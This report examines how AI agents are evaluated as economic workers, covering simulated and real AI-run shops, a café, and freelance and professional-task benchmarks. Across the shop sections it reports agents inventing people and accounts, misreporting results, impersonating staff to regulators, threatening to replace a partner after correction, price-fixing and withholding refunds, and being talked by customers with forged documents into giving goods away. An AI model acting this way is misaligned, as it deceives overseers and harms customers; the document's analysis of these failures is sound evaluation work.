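An agent's mistakes in a simulation don't harm real customers. Nobody is actually denied a refund or charged a cartel's price for drinks, so researchers can watch what an agent does without intervening, which would be irresponsible in a real shop. Simulated runs are also fairly cheap. Andon Labs reports that one simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

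Simulated businesses also make plenty of sales. By contrast, in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI systems start real businesses, eight of the listed businesses had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. It is hard to tell a good manager from a bad one with numbers this small.

Simulations are also easy to repeat, at least when fixed rules decide what happens. In E-Commerce Bench, two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money. Qwen3.7-Max's five runs there ended with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790. Most of that spread must come from the model's own decisions, whereas in a real shop nobody could separate the effects of inconsistent management from those of a bad month.

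Petersson argues in Latent Space that having no maximum score is another advantage, because on a test marked out of 100, errors in the questions can make the difference between 92 and 93 meaningless. But each simulated market still has limits. In one example from E-Commerce Bench, daily caps on sales per shop and per product category cut an accessory's expected sales from 128 to nine.

Long simulations also reveal failures that a short test would miss, such as an agent returning to a supplier that cheated it. Agents in E-Commerce Bench made 1,141 deals with dishonest suppliers, and 943 of those were for an item the agent bought from the same supplier more than once during the year. For 17 of the 18 models, dishonest suppliers also made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on.

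## Agents running real shops

Since early 2025, Andon Labs and its partners have put agents in charge of office vending machines, a gift shop and a café. The shop in Anthropic's offices eventually made money in most weeks. The other businesses lost money or made very little.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also secretly played the wholesaler, so supply was partly simulated even though the customers were real.

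Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they built the first version in about three days by taking the Vending-Bench code and replacing the simulated sales with real ones. They expected the agent to study sales figures and pick snacks, but customers used Slack to order unusual items.

The shop lost money. Its value fell most sharply when the agent bought many tungsten cubes, after a joke request had turned into a craze, and priced them below cost. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

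The agent gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. If they all used it, the shop would collect about 75% of its list prices and lose money on any item marked up by less than a third. The agent agreed to scrap discount codes, then brought them back within days. On March 31 it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. It concluded that it would not hire the agent.

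A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when the shop used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, look up prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A second agent acted as chief executive and a third designed merchandise. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London.

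Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures deduct model fees or the cost of all the human help. In one message, the chief executive agent reported $2,649 in revenue so far that quarter against a target of $15,000, and understated the gap by $64.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The chief executive agent was less useful. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The models, tools and instructions changed over the same months, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. Tungsten cubes also became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop paid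 for it.

People still had to stop the agents from acting on bad decisions. The two main agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a kind of deal that US law has banned since 1958. The shop's agent also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let Anthropic test both versions on the newspaper's staff. Joanna Stern, the reporter who hosted the vending machine, wrote an account that To Vima republished. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

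The phase-one version ran first, and nearly 70 journalists joined its Slack channel. After one sent more than 140 messages to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, the agent announced a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved that purchase. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the console.

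After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a chief executive agent. This version refused price cuts until a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all profit-making. Both agents accepted the document, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that the agent lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude.

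The same customers tested both versions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one in Anthropic's office. But by the second week they had practice at fooling the agent. The trial also measured resistance to manipulation more than ordinary shopkeeping, because the 70 customers were competing to bankrupt the shop.

### Seven machines and $14,000 in sales

Andon Labs had by then placed similar machines in the offices of several AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 per machine. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

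One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. After being asked about the shop's finances, it sought advice from Andon Labs and cancelled the orders.

These losses were never actually incurred because a person had to approve each purchase. The same check blocked a sale after a customer impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The fleet's published results are therefore better than the agents would have achieved alone.

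### A gift shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to turn a profit while spending less than $100,000, although SFist (2026) reports that the founders didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the lease costs $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in total. The $100,000 would cover only about 13 months of rent, even if the agent spent nothing on stock or wages.

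The founders told Good Morning America that the agent had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of goods. If the shop kept half of each sale after paying for the product, it would need to sell $15,000 a month to cover the rent. The agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted an SFGate reporter who found that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that sales brought in far less than the AI cost to run.

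The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves $2,500 for the stock, two employees' wages and the model's fees, and sales were too low to cover the rest of those costs. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff, so their wages may be recorded in a different account.

The founders' choices caused some of the poor sales. According to the Shop! Association, they left off price tags so that customers would have to ask the agent, which customers do by picking up a telephone receiver. SFGate's reporter wasn't allowed to buy a soda from the clerk, and the agent misheard the brand name Olipop as "lollipop". But the agent chose the stock, and the reporter found little worth buying.

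The agent also had trouble managing staff. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired workers, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. According to ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, the shop had no scheduled staff for three days, and the agent then played down the mistake. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that someone first had to remind the agent of the attendance policy it had written.

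Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini, also opened in April. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it made 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in sales in two weeks. *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah, puts sales by May at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs, so these figures don't show whether the café's daily sales cover its daily costs.

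Fresh food was difficult for the agent. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. PYMNTS reports that the agent also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, one barista is happy with the salary but complains about the right to disconnect from work.

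### What people did in each business

The agents' results depended on a lot of human work, and only some of its cost appears in the published figures.

| Business | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop, phase one | Products, prices, restocking decisions, customer messages | Stocked the fridge for a fee, acted as wholesaler |
| Anthropic's shop, phase two | The same, plus supplier research and merchandise design | Delivered and shelved goods, checked purchases, cancelled bad deals |
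| *Wall Street Journal* machine | Products, prices, customer messages | Received, shelved and recorded the stock |
| Andon Labs' fleet | Products, prices, suppliers | Restocked, approved purchases, monitored the agents |
| Andon Market | Products, prices, suppliers, hiring, schedules, checkout | Looked after the shop floor, repaired the agent's tools |
| Stockholm café | Permits, menu, suppliers, hiring | Made and served the coffee |

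Accounts differ on how independent Andon Market's agent is. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes an agent with authority over every meaningful decision. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post the agent wrote 13 days after the store opened, lists orders that nobody approved in advance. But SFGate's reporter writes that people must rubber-stamp all the agent's decisions. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist, and that he sometimes ignores its instructions. The agent's own post is weak evidence, especially since it had played down its scheduling mistake.

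### What the simulations predicted

Some failures from the simulations also appeared in real shops. In Vending-Bench, an agent reported its daily fee to the FBI. In Anthropic's office, the shop agent threatened to replace Andon Labs after staff corrected its story about an employee it had invented. That agent also got stuck in useless activity, as o3-mini had in Vending-Bench, and sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night with the AI agent acting as its chief executive.

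Agents were dishonest in different ways in simulations and in real shops. In Andon Labs' simulations, newer Claude models hurt customers by keeping refunds they owed and fixing prices. The agents in the 2025 fleet of real shops gave too much away, and nearly all the lies that Andon Labs found there were meant to please someone. For example, GPT-5 described in detail a purchasing tool that it didn't have. The difference may come from the models, since the real trials used older ones, or from the simulator, where customers can't beg for discounts or forge documents, so a model's excessive generosity wouldn't show. Testing the newer models in the office shops would help to separate these explanations.

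Vending-Bench 2 made suppliers more dishonest, but the people who exploited the agents in the real vending trials were mostly customers. The vending simulations also leave out food spoilage, late employees and city regulators.

There is little evidence that models with higher simulated scores run real shops better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a profit in Vending-Bench 2 but lost money in Andon Market. This is weak evidence about the simulation's accuracy, because Andon Market's rent, about $250 a day, is more than a hundred times the daily fee in the original Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' fleet used six models, but the company published their sales as one total. A proper test would be to run several models in the same machine, with the same scaffold, and compare their ranking with the simulated one.

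### The missing human manager

No real trial had a human manager running a comparable shop as a control. Anthropic wrote that its agent did worse than one would expect of a human manager, but didn't test one. Fortune quotes a founder of Andon Labs who doubts that people could do much better, which is also untested.

A person running these shops might well have lost money too. Hiring someone for ten hours a week at $25 an hour costs about $1,000 a month, while the average machine in the 2025 fleet had sold only about $2,000 of goods in total. An experienced shopkeeper might not have covered the rent at Andon Market either, particularly without price tags.

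A fair comparison would give a human manager the same budget, premises and rules as the agent. Customers should not know whether a human or an AI is in charge, because some visit out of curiosity about AI and others try to trick it. In an office shop, the human manager could answer on Slack under the same name as the agent. Researchers would also have to record every hour of outside help, give both managers the same protection against bad purchases, and compare the model's fees with the human's wage.

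The trial would also have to be long. Suppose weekly profit has a standard deviation of $400, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a $200 difference between the managers. Using the usual 5% significance level, each manager needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (400 / 200)² ≈ 63 weeks

Comparing AI and human managers by alternating them in one shop would take about 126 weeks. A trial with ten similar shops, five under each kind of manager, could finish in about 13 weeks. Swapping managers halfway would reduce the effect of differences between locations, though the new manager would inherit any discounts and store credit the previous one had promised. In September 2026, Andon Labs released a research preview of Pion, the software behind its businesses, for other organisations to use. Those organisations could provide enough shops for such a trial if some owners agreed to keep a human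 manager.

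## Freelance projects compared with the work clients paid for

None of the real shops had a human manager for comparison. The Remote Labor Index has a human baseline because it uses freelance projects that people had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI bought the projects, gave the same briefs to agents and had people compare the results. The best agent matched or beat the freelancer on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and on 41.3% in November 2026. Some of this rise may come from better scaffolds and larger budgets.

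### Buying finished projects

Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work. They dropped categories that need physical labour, a team or conversations with the client, and those whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Evaluators also had to be able to view every deliverable in a web browser, which ruled out desktop applications.

The researchers advertised jobs in the remaining categories and hired 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the platform. They collected 550 projects, paying $41 on average for each sample of past work. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some unusual kinds of work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

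Each project consists of a brief, the client's input files and the freelancer's deliverable. In one, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of an apartment. The freelancer produced three bathroom designs with realistic images, six furniture layouts, and plans for the lighting, sockets and floors, all of which had to be consistent.

The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raise these averages. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Together, the projects took more than 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991. Some of the prices are the freelancers' estimates of a fair fee for redoing the work, not what clients paid.

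The choice of projects affects the scores in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes agents look worse than they would on Upwork as a whole. But they also left out work that requires talking to clients, which would probably be hard for agents. The remaining tasks are also more self-contained than whole jobs, as Brand and Burnham point out, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that agents can do 41.3% of remote work.

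### How evaluators judge the work

The agent receives the brief and the input files, along with an instruction not to ask questions. An evaluator then reads the brief, looks through the freelancer's deliverable and compares it with the agent's. The evaluator gives the agent's work one of three ratings, with a written reason:

1. It is not as good as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would reject it.
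2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better than the freelancer's.

Evaluators should forgive minor flaws in the agent's work if the freelancer's work has similar ones. They have up to 20 minutes, but can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. They averaged 11.4 minutes in the first round.

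Three evaluators rate each deliverable independently, and the agent is counted as having completed the project if at least two of them give a rating of 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues then rechecked every success. They also regraded 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no deliverable that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

Evaluators may still make occasional mistakes even if all 50 verdicts in a sample are correct. If they wrongly rejected 5.8% of deliverables, about one in twenty samples of 50 would still contain no mistakes. At that error rate, the launch score of 2.5% should have been about 8%.

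Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each approved a random 3% of the deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Agreement would be a much better test of the grading now that the best agent succeeds on 41% of projects, because two people approving projects at random at that rate would agree only about half the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved and their mistakes became harder to spot.

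The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge until its average score for four older models matched the evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. It ranked the models almost correctly but couldn't reliably operate the design software needed to check the files. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator would notice this only by opening the 3D model.

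The design would benefit from having a second freelancer attempt the same brief as a control. Another professional might match the original freelancer's work on only 60% or 80% of projects. Until someone measures this, 41.3% can't be read as a share of what a typical freelancer would achieve. Commissioning second attempts at 40 projects would cost about $25,000 at the average price.

### Automation rate, relative ranking and dollars earned

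The automation rate gives no credit for near misses, so an agent that almost satisfied the client scores the same as one that delivered an empty file.

To measure smaller improvements, evaluators also compare the deliverables of two agents directly. They choose the one that comes closer to completing the project, or the better one if both succeed. If one evaluator prefers the first, another prefers the second and a third sees no difference, the result is a tie. Mazeika and colleagues convert these preferences into Elo scores, a rating system familiar from chess. They set the freelancers' score at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. At launch Manus, a general-purpose agent, scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. The 98-point gap implies odds of

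10^(98/400) ≈ 1.8 to 1

so evaluators would be expected to prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time.

Dollars earned is the total that freelancers charged for the projects the agent completed. The table shows all three measures at launch. The number of completed projects follows from the automation rate, and the last column divides dollars earned by that number.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Elo score | Dollars earned | Average price |
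|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 | $172 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 | $105 |

The measures rank the agents differently. GPT-5 earned more than Grok 4 although it completed fewer projects, and ChatGPT agent had a higher Elo score than two agents that completed more. The agents completed so few projects that one more or one fewer would change most of these rankings. Every agent's completed projects were much cheaper than the $633 average. Manus, for example, had an automation rate of 2.5% but earned only 1.2% of the available money.

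Another measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which agents reduce the cost of the whole set of projects. Suppose there are three projects, priced at $100, $300 and $600, and an agent completes only the first, for $5 in model fees. The cost of the set falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a similar measure that averages the percentage saved on each project, which in this example is 32% (the average of 95%, 0% and 0%). This second method gives cheap projects as much weight as expensive ones.

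### Why the agents' work failed

At launch, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four groups. Some deliverables had more than one problem:

- **Poor quality (45.6%).** Agents drew childlike pictures from basic shapes, or supplied robotic voice-overs.
- **Incomplete work (35.7%).** One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.
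- **Corrupted or unusable files (17.6%).** Some files were empty or in the wrong format.
- **Inconsistencies (14.8%).** A house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next.

A freelancer would notice more than half of these problems on opening the finished file. The early agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a drawing or playing a game. They did best on sound effects, audio mixing, logos, advertisements, reports and interactive charts, where they could produce the whole deliverable by writing text or code or using an image or audio tool.

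Newer agents fail in less obvious ways. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted it. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, projects with many files that have to match, such as architectural drawings, were still among the hardest in November 2026.

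### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score rose slowly at first. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17%, or ten projects, using Anthropic's Claude Cowork scaffold. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models, all of which scored higher.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the three, but two different scores have been published for it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it completed 16.1% of the 218 projects the researchers could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model, which corresponds to 35 projects. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of all 240 projects, so Fable 5 apparently completed three of the remaining 22.

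Scale Labs' ranking says there is no confidence interval for the automation rate, but it is possible to calculate one by treating the projects as a random sample of similar work. Wilson's formula, which remains reliable when successes are rare, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the automation rate, n is the number of projects and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Fable 5, p is 38/240 and the interval runs from 11.8% to 21.0%. The table does the same for other agents.

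| Agent | Published | Automation rate | Projects completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | 16.2% to 26.4% |
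| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 35.2% to 47.6% |

The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 probably isn't. The intervals don't account for grading mistakes or for variation between an agent's attempts at the same project.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the 41.3%, and Welingelichte Kringen gives the same figure from the benchmark's November 10 ranking. The previous Fable model, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. The rise from 43 projects to 99 is far too large to be due to chance.

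The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months fits this, since it is four doublings. But the pace can't last, because two more doublings would take the score to 165%.

### Models, scaffolds and budgets

The agents also worked under much better conditions in July 2026 than at launch. In the first round, each project had a budget of at most $30, and sessions in Scale AI's own scaffold ended after an hour by default. The average deliverable cost only $2.34 to produce.

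In July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The researchers used Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's, and let both operate graphical programs. They also added a second agent that examined each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This addresses the main weakness of the early agents, which rarely checked their own work critically.

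The Center for AI Safety doesn't report scores for any older model under these conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise comes from the models. The most useful evidence is the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because both used the same scaffold. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher, which is 56% of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but that gain comes from the model and its larger budget together. The other 5.8 points come from an unknown mixture of better models, better scaffolds and larger budgets.

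The November results suggest that models account for a larger share of the gain since launch. Agents still had up to 24 hours and a fixed budget for each project, according to Welingelichte Kringen. If the rest of the set-up was also the same as in July, the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 came from the model. Including the gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, models would then account for about 33 of the 39 points gained since launch, though the larger budget complicates this estimate.

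A direct test would be to run Opus 4.6 under the July conditions. At $50 per project, model fees would be at most $12,000, and grading would take about 137 hours if three evaluators each spent 11.4 minutes per project. The answer would still be incomplete, because a strong model may benefit more than a weak one from extra time and a critic.

### SWE-Lancer and prices as a score

Dollars earned is a secondary measure in the Remote Labor Index, but it is the headline measure in SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs that OpenAI published in February 2025. In some jobs, the model writes code for tasks ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, and automated tests check the result. In the others, the model acts as a manager choosing among freelancers' proposals, and it earns the price of the job if it picks the one the real manager chose.

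The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $208,000 of the $500,800 available in the public part of the benchmark, or 42%. It completed only 26% of the coding jobs but did better at choosing proposals, and those jobs carried more than half of the money. These earnings are notional, since no client paid the model. The jobs came from Expensify's public code repository, so the accepted fixes may be in later models' training data, which would make high scores harder to interpret.

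Researchers use prices as an outside measure of value. A client who pays $500 presumably wants the result, whereas a benchmark's designers might overrate a clever puzzle. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, who built SWE-Lancer, also argue that payouts give a natural scale of difficulty, because harder jobs usually pay more. Mazeika and colleagues want to connect the debate about automation to actual transactions.

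Prices follow the amount of human work fairly closely. In the Remote Labor Index, the correlation between price and completion time is 0.785 when both are on logarithmic scales, so time accounts for about 62% of the variation in price. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates in the July results did not fall as human completion time rose. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, yet it can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A high price is therefore weak evidence that a project is hard for an agent.

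Bargaining and location account for some of the remaining variation. The average project in the Remote Labor Index paid about $22 an hour. Suppose one designer charges $300 for the stationery shop's catalogue and another, in a city with higher rents, charges $900 for equally good work. An agent that matches the catalogue earns three times as much for the same work if the researchers happened to recruit the second designer.

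Prices also change over time. Mazeika and colleagues think that their figures understate current values because they didn't adjust for inflation. However, AI may lower the price of some work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, on 2.3 million Upwork contracts. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release, and clients shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Scoring an agent at the old prices may therefore overstate what clients would now pay for its work.

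A few large projects can also decide the result. The most expensive project in the Remote Labor Index cost $22,500, or 15.6% of the total value. An agent that completed only this project would earn 13 times as much as Manus did, but its automation rate would be 0.4%. Mazeika and colleagues report that prices roughly follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In such a distribution, with a median of $200 and a mean of $633, the most expensive tenth of projects account for about 59% of the money and the cheapest half for only 6%. One grading mistake on a large project could outweigh dozens of correct grades on small ones. Reporting the automation rate alongside the dollars, as Mazeika and colleagues do, makes it easier to detect when a few large projects have decided the result.

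The most serious omission is what clients lose on failed attempts. Dollars earned counts only successes. Autoflation subtracts the model fees for successful projects, but it treats a failed attempt as if the client had gone straight to a freelancer, without paying for the attempt or spending time finding out that the work was bad.

At launch, an agent with Manus's 2.5% success rate needed an average of 40 attempts for each success. At an average of $2.34 each, those attempts would cost about $94, and checking them at 11.4 minutes each would take 7.6 hours. If the checker earned the freelancers' average of $22 an hour, the total would be about $261, leaving little saving on a project worth $287 on average. A client might need even longer to check the work, because the evaluators had the freelancer's finished work to compare it with.

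Higher scores reduce this problem, but larger budgets can bring it back. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project in July, each success would have cost $947 in fees, more than the average price of a project. The real figure is lower because most projects finished within the budget. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, each success would cost at most $363. Clients could reduce the cost further by using agents only for work they usually complete successfully, such as logos and sound effects, and hiring freelancers for the rest.

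## Professional tasks judged by experts in the occupation

In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators decide whether a client would accept the agent's work on a freelance project. In GDPval, which OpenAI published in autumn 2025, experienced members of an occupation compare an AI model's work with another professional's and say which they prefer. The best model matched or beat the professional in 48% of GDPval comparisons at launch and in 74% by February 2026, when the best agent succeeded on about 4% of the freelance projects. Much of that gap exists because GDPval's tasks are mostly research, writing and office files that take a professional about a day, while the freelance projects are mostly multimedia work and average 29 hours.

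### Who wrote the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by their total wages, but kept only those that are mostly digital. To identify these, they used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, and the researchers weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation qualified if digital tasks carried at least 60% of the weight. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

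OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years of experience in one of these occupations, and 14 on average. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10% did. Each expert wrote a request based on their own work, usually attached some files, and supplied the finished deliverable. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list while following World Health Organization standards. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average, and one of them had to confirm that a colleague could complete it from the information given.

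The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. The published results come from a "gold" subset of 220, five per occupation. The task writers estimated a median length of five hours and a maximum of 100 hours for this subset, and reviewers checked the estimates. Brand and Burnham describe the times as coming from experts who completed the tasks, but the paper calls them self-reported.

### Blind comparison and its noise

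The graders work in the same occupation as the task writer. They see the request, the attached files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and rank the deliverables. For each model, OpenAI collected three attempts at every gold task and had three people grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons. A comparison takes more than an hour on average.

The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who uses these models at work could probably guess which deliverable came from a person.

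Graders also disagree with each other fairly often. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Human graders averaged 71% agreement, compared with the 50% expected if both graders flipped coins.

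A simple model shows what this does to the scores. Leave ties aside and suppose that every grader picks the truly better piece with the same probability p. Two graders then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and 71% agreement implies that p is about 0.82. A model whose work was better on every task would win only 82% of comparisons, and a model whose work was worse on every task would still win 18%. Random disagreement therefore pulls every score towards 50%, and GDPval may stop distinguishing between strong models well before they reach 100%.

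OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agrees with human graders 66% of the time. Human graders agree with each other 71% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%, so the automatic grader is 16 points above chance and people are 21 points above. The automatic grader cannot handle 12 of the 220 tasks, because it has no internet access, runs only Python and transcribes speech poorly. It also agrees least with people when it grades OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own writing. It could help a developer compare two versions of a prompt quickly, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders for measuring a model against professionals.

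### From 12% to 74%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, compared with 39% for GPT-5, 35% for o3 and 12% for GPT-4o. Models came closest to parity in government, retail and wholesale work. They did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

The next large rise came with GPT-5.2. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports that the standard version won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and the more expensive Pro version 74.1%, and concludes that AI had gone from a "skilled intern" to a "senior manager" for many tasks. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because graders compared finished documents, and much of a senior manager's work is deciding which documents the firm needs. Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review breaks down the same figures. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50%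 and tied 21%. They add that OpenAI has not said how many people judge each deliverable in these later rounds.

By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting results on a successor, GDPval v2, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as an internal benchmark of long workflows from real projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That gain doesn't show how often either model matches a professional, so it can't extend the series that ends at 74%.

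Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs its own version, GDPval-AA, with AI models as judges. The first version compared models only with each other, so it could not produce a win-or-tie rate against people. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 revision replaced the single AI judge with three and set the professionals' deliverables at about 1,000 on the Elo scale. A model above 1,000 should win more than half of its comparisons with the professionals' work.

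Such a score reflects the preferences of three AI judges. It shouldn't be presented as comparable to OpenAI's 74%, especially since The Decoder reports that an AI judge in the Remote Labor Index scored new models 2.5 to 3 times too high.

### Beating one submission

A model equals a professional when its win-or-tie rate is 50% plus half the tie rate, not 50% as readers often assume. For example, two equally good professionals whose work ties 20% of the time would each win 40% of comparisons, so each would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Claude Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rate of 47.6% was below parity, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% was clearly above its parity level of 57%.

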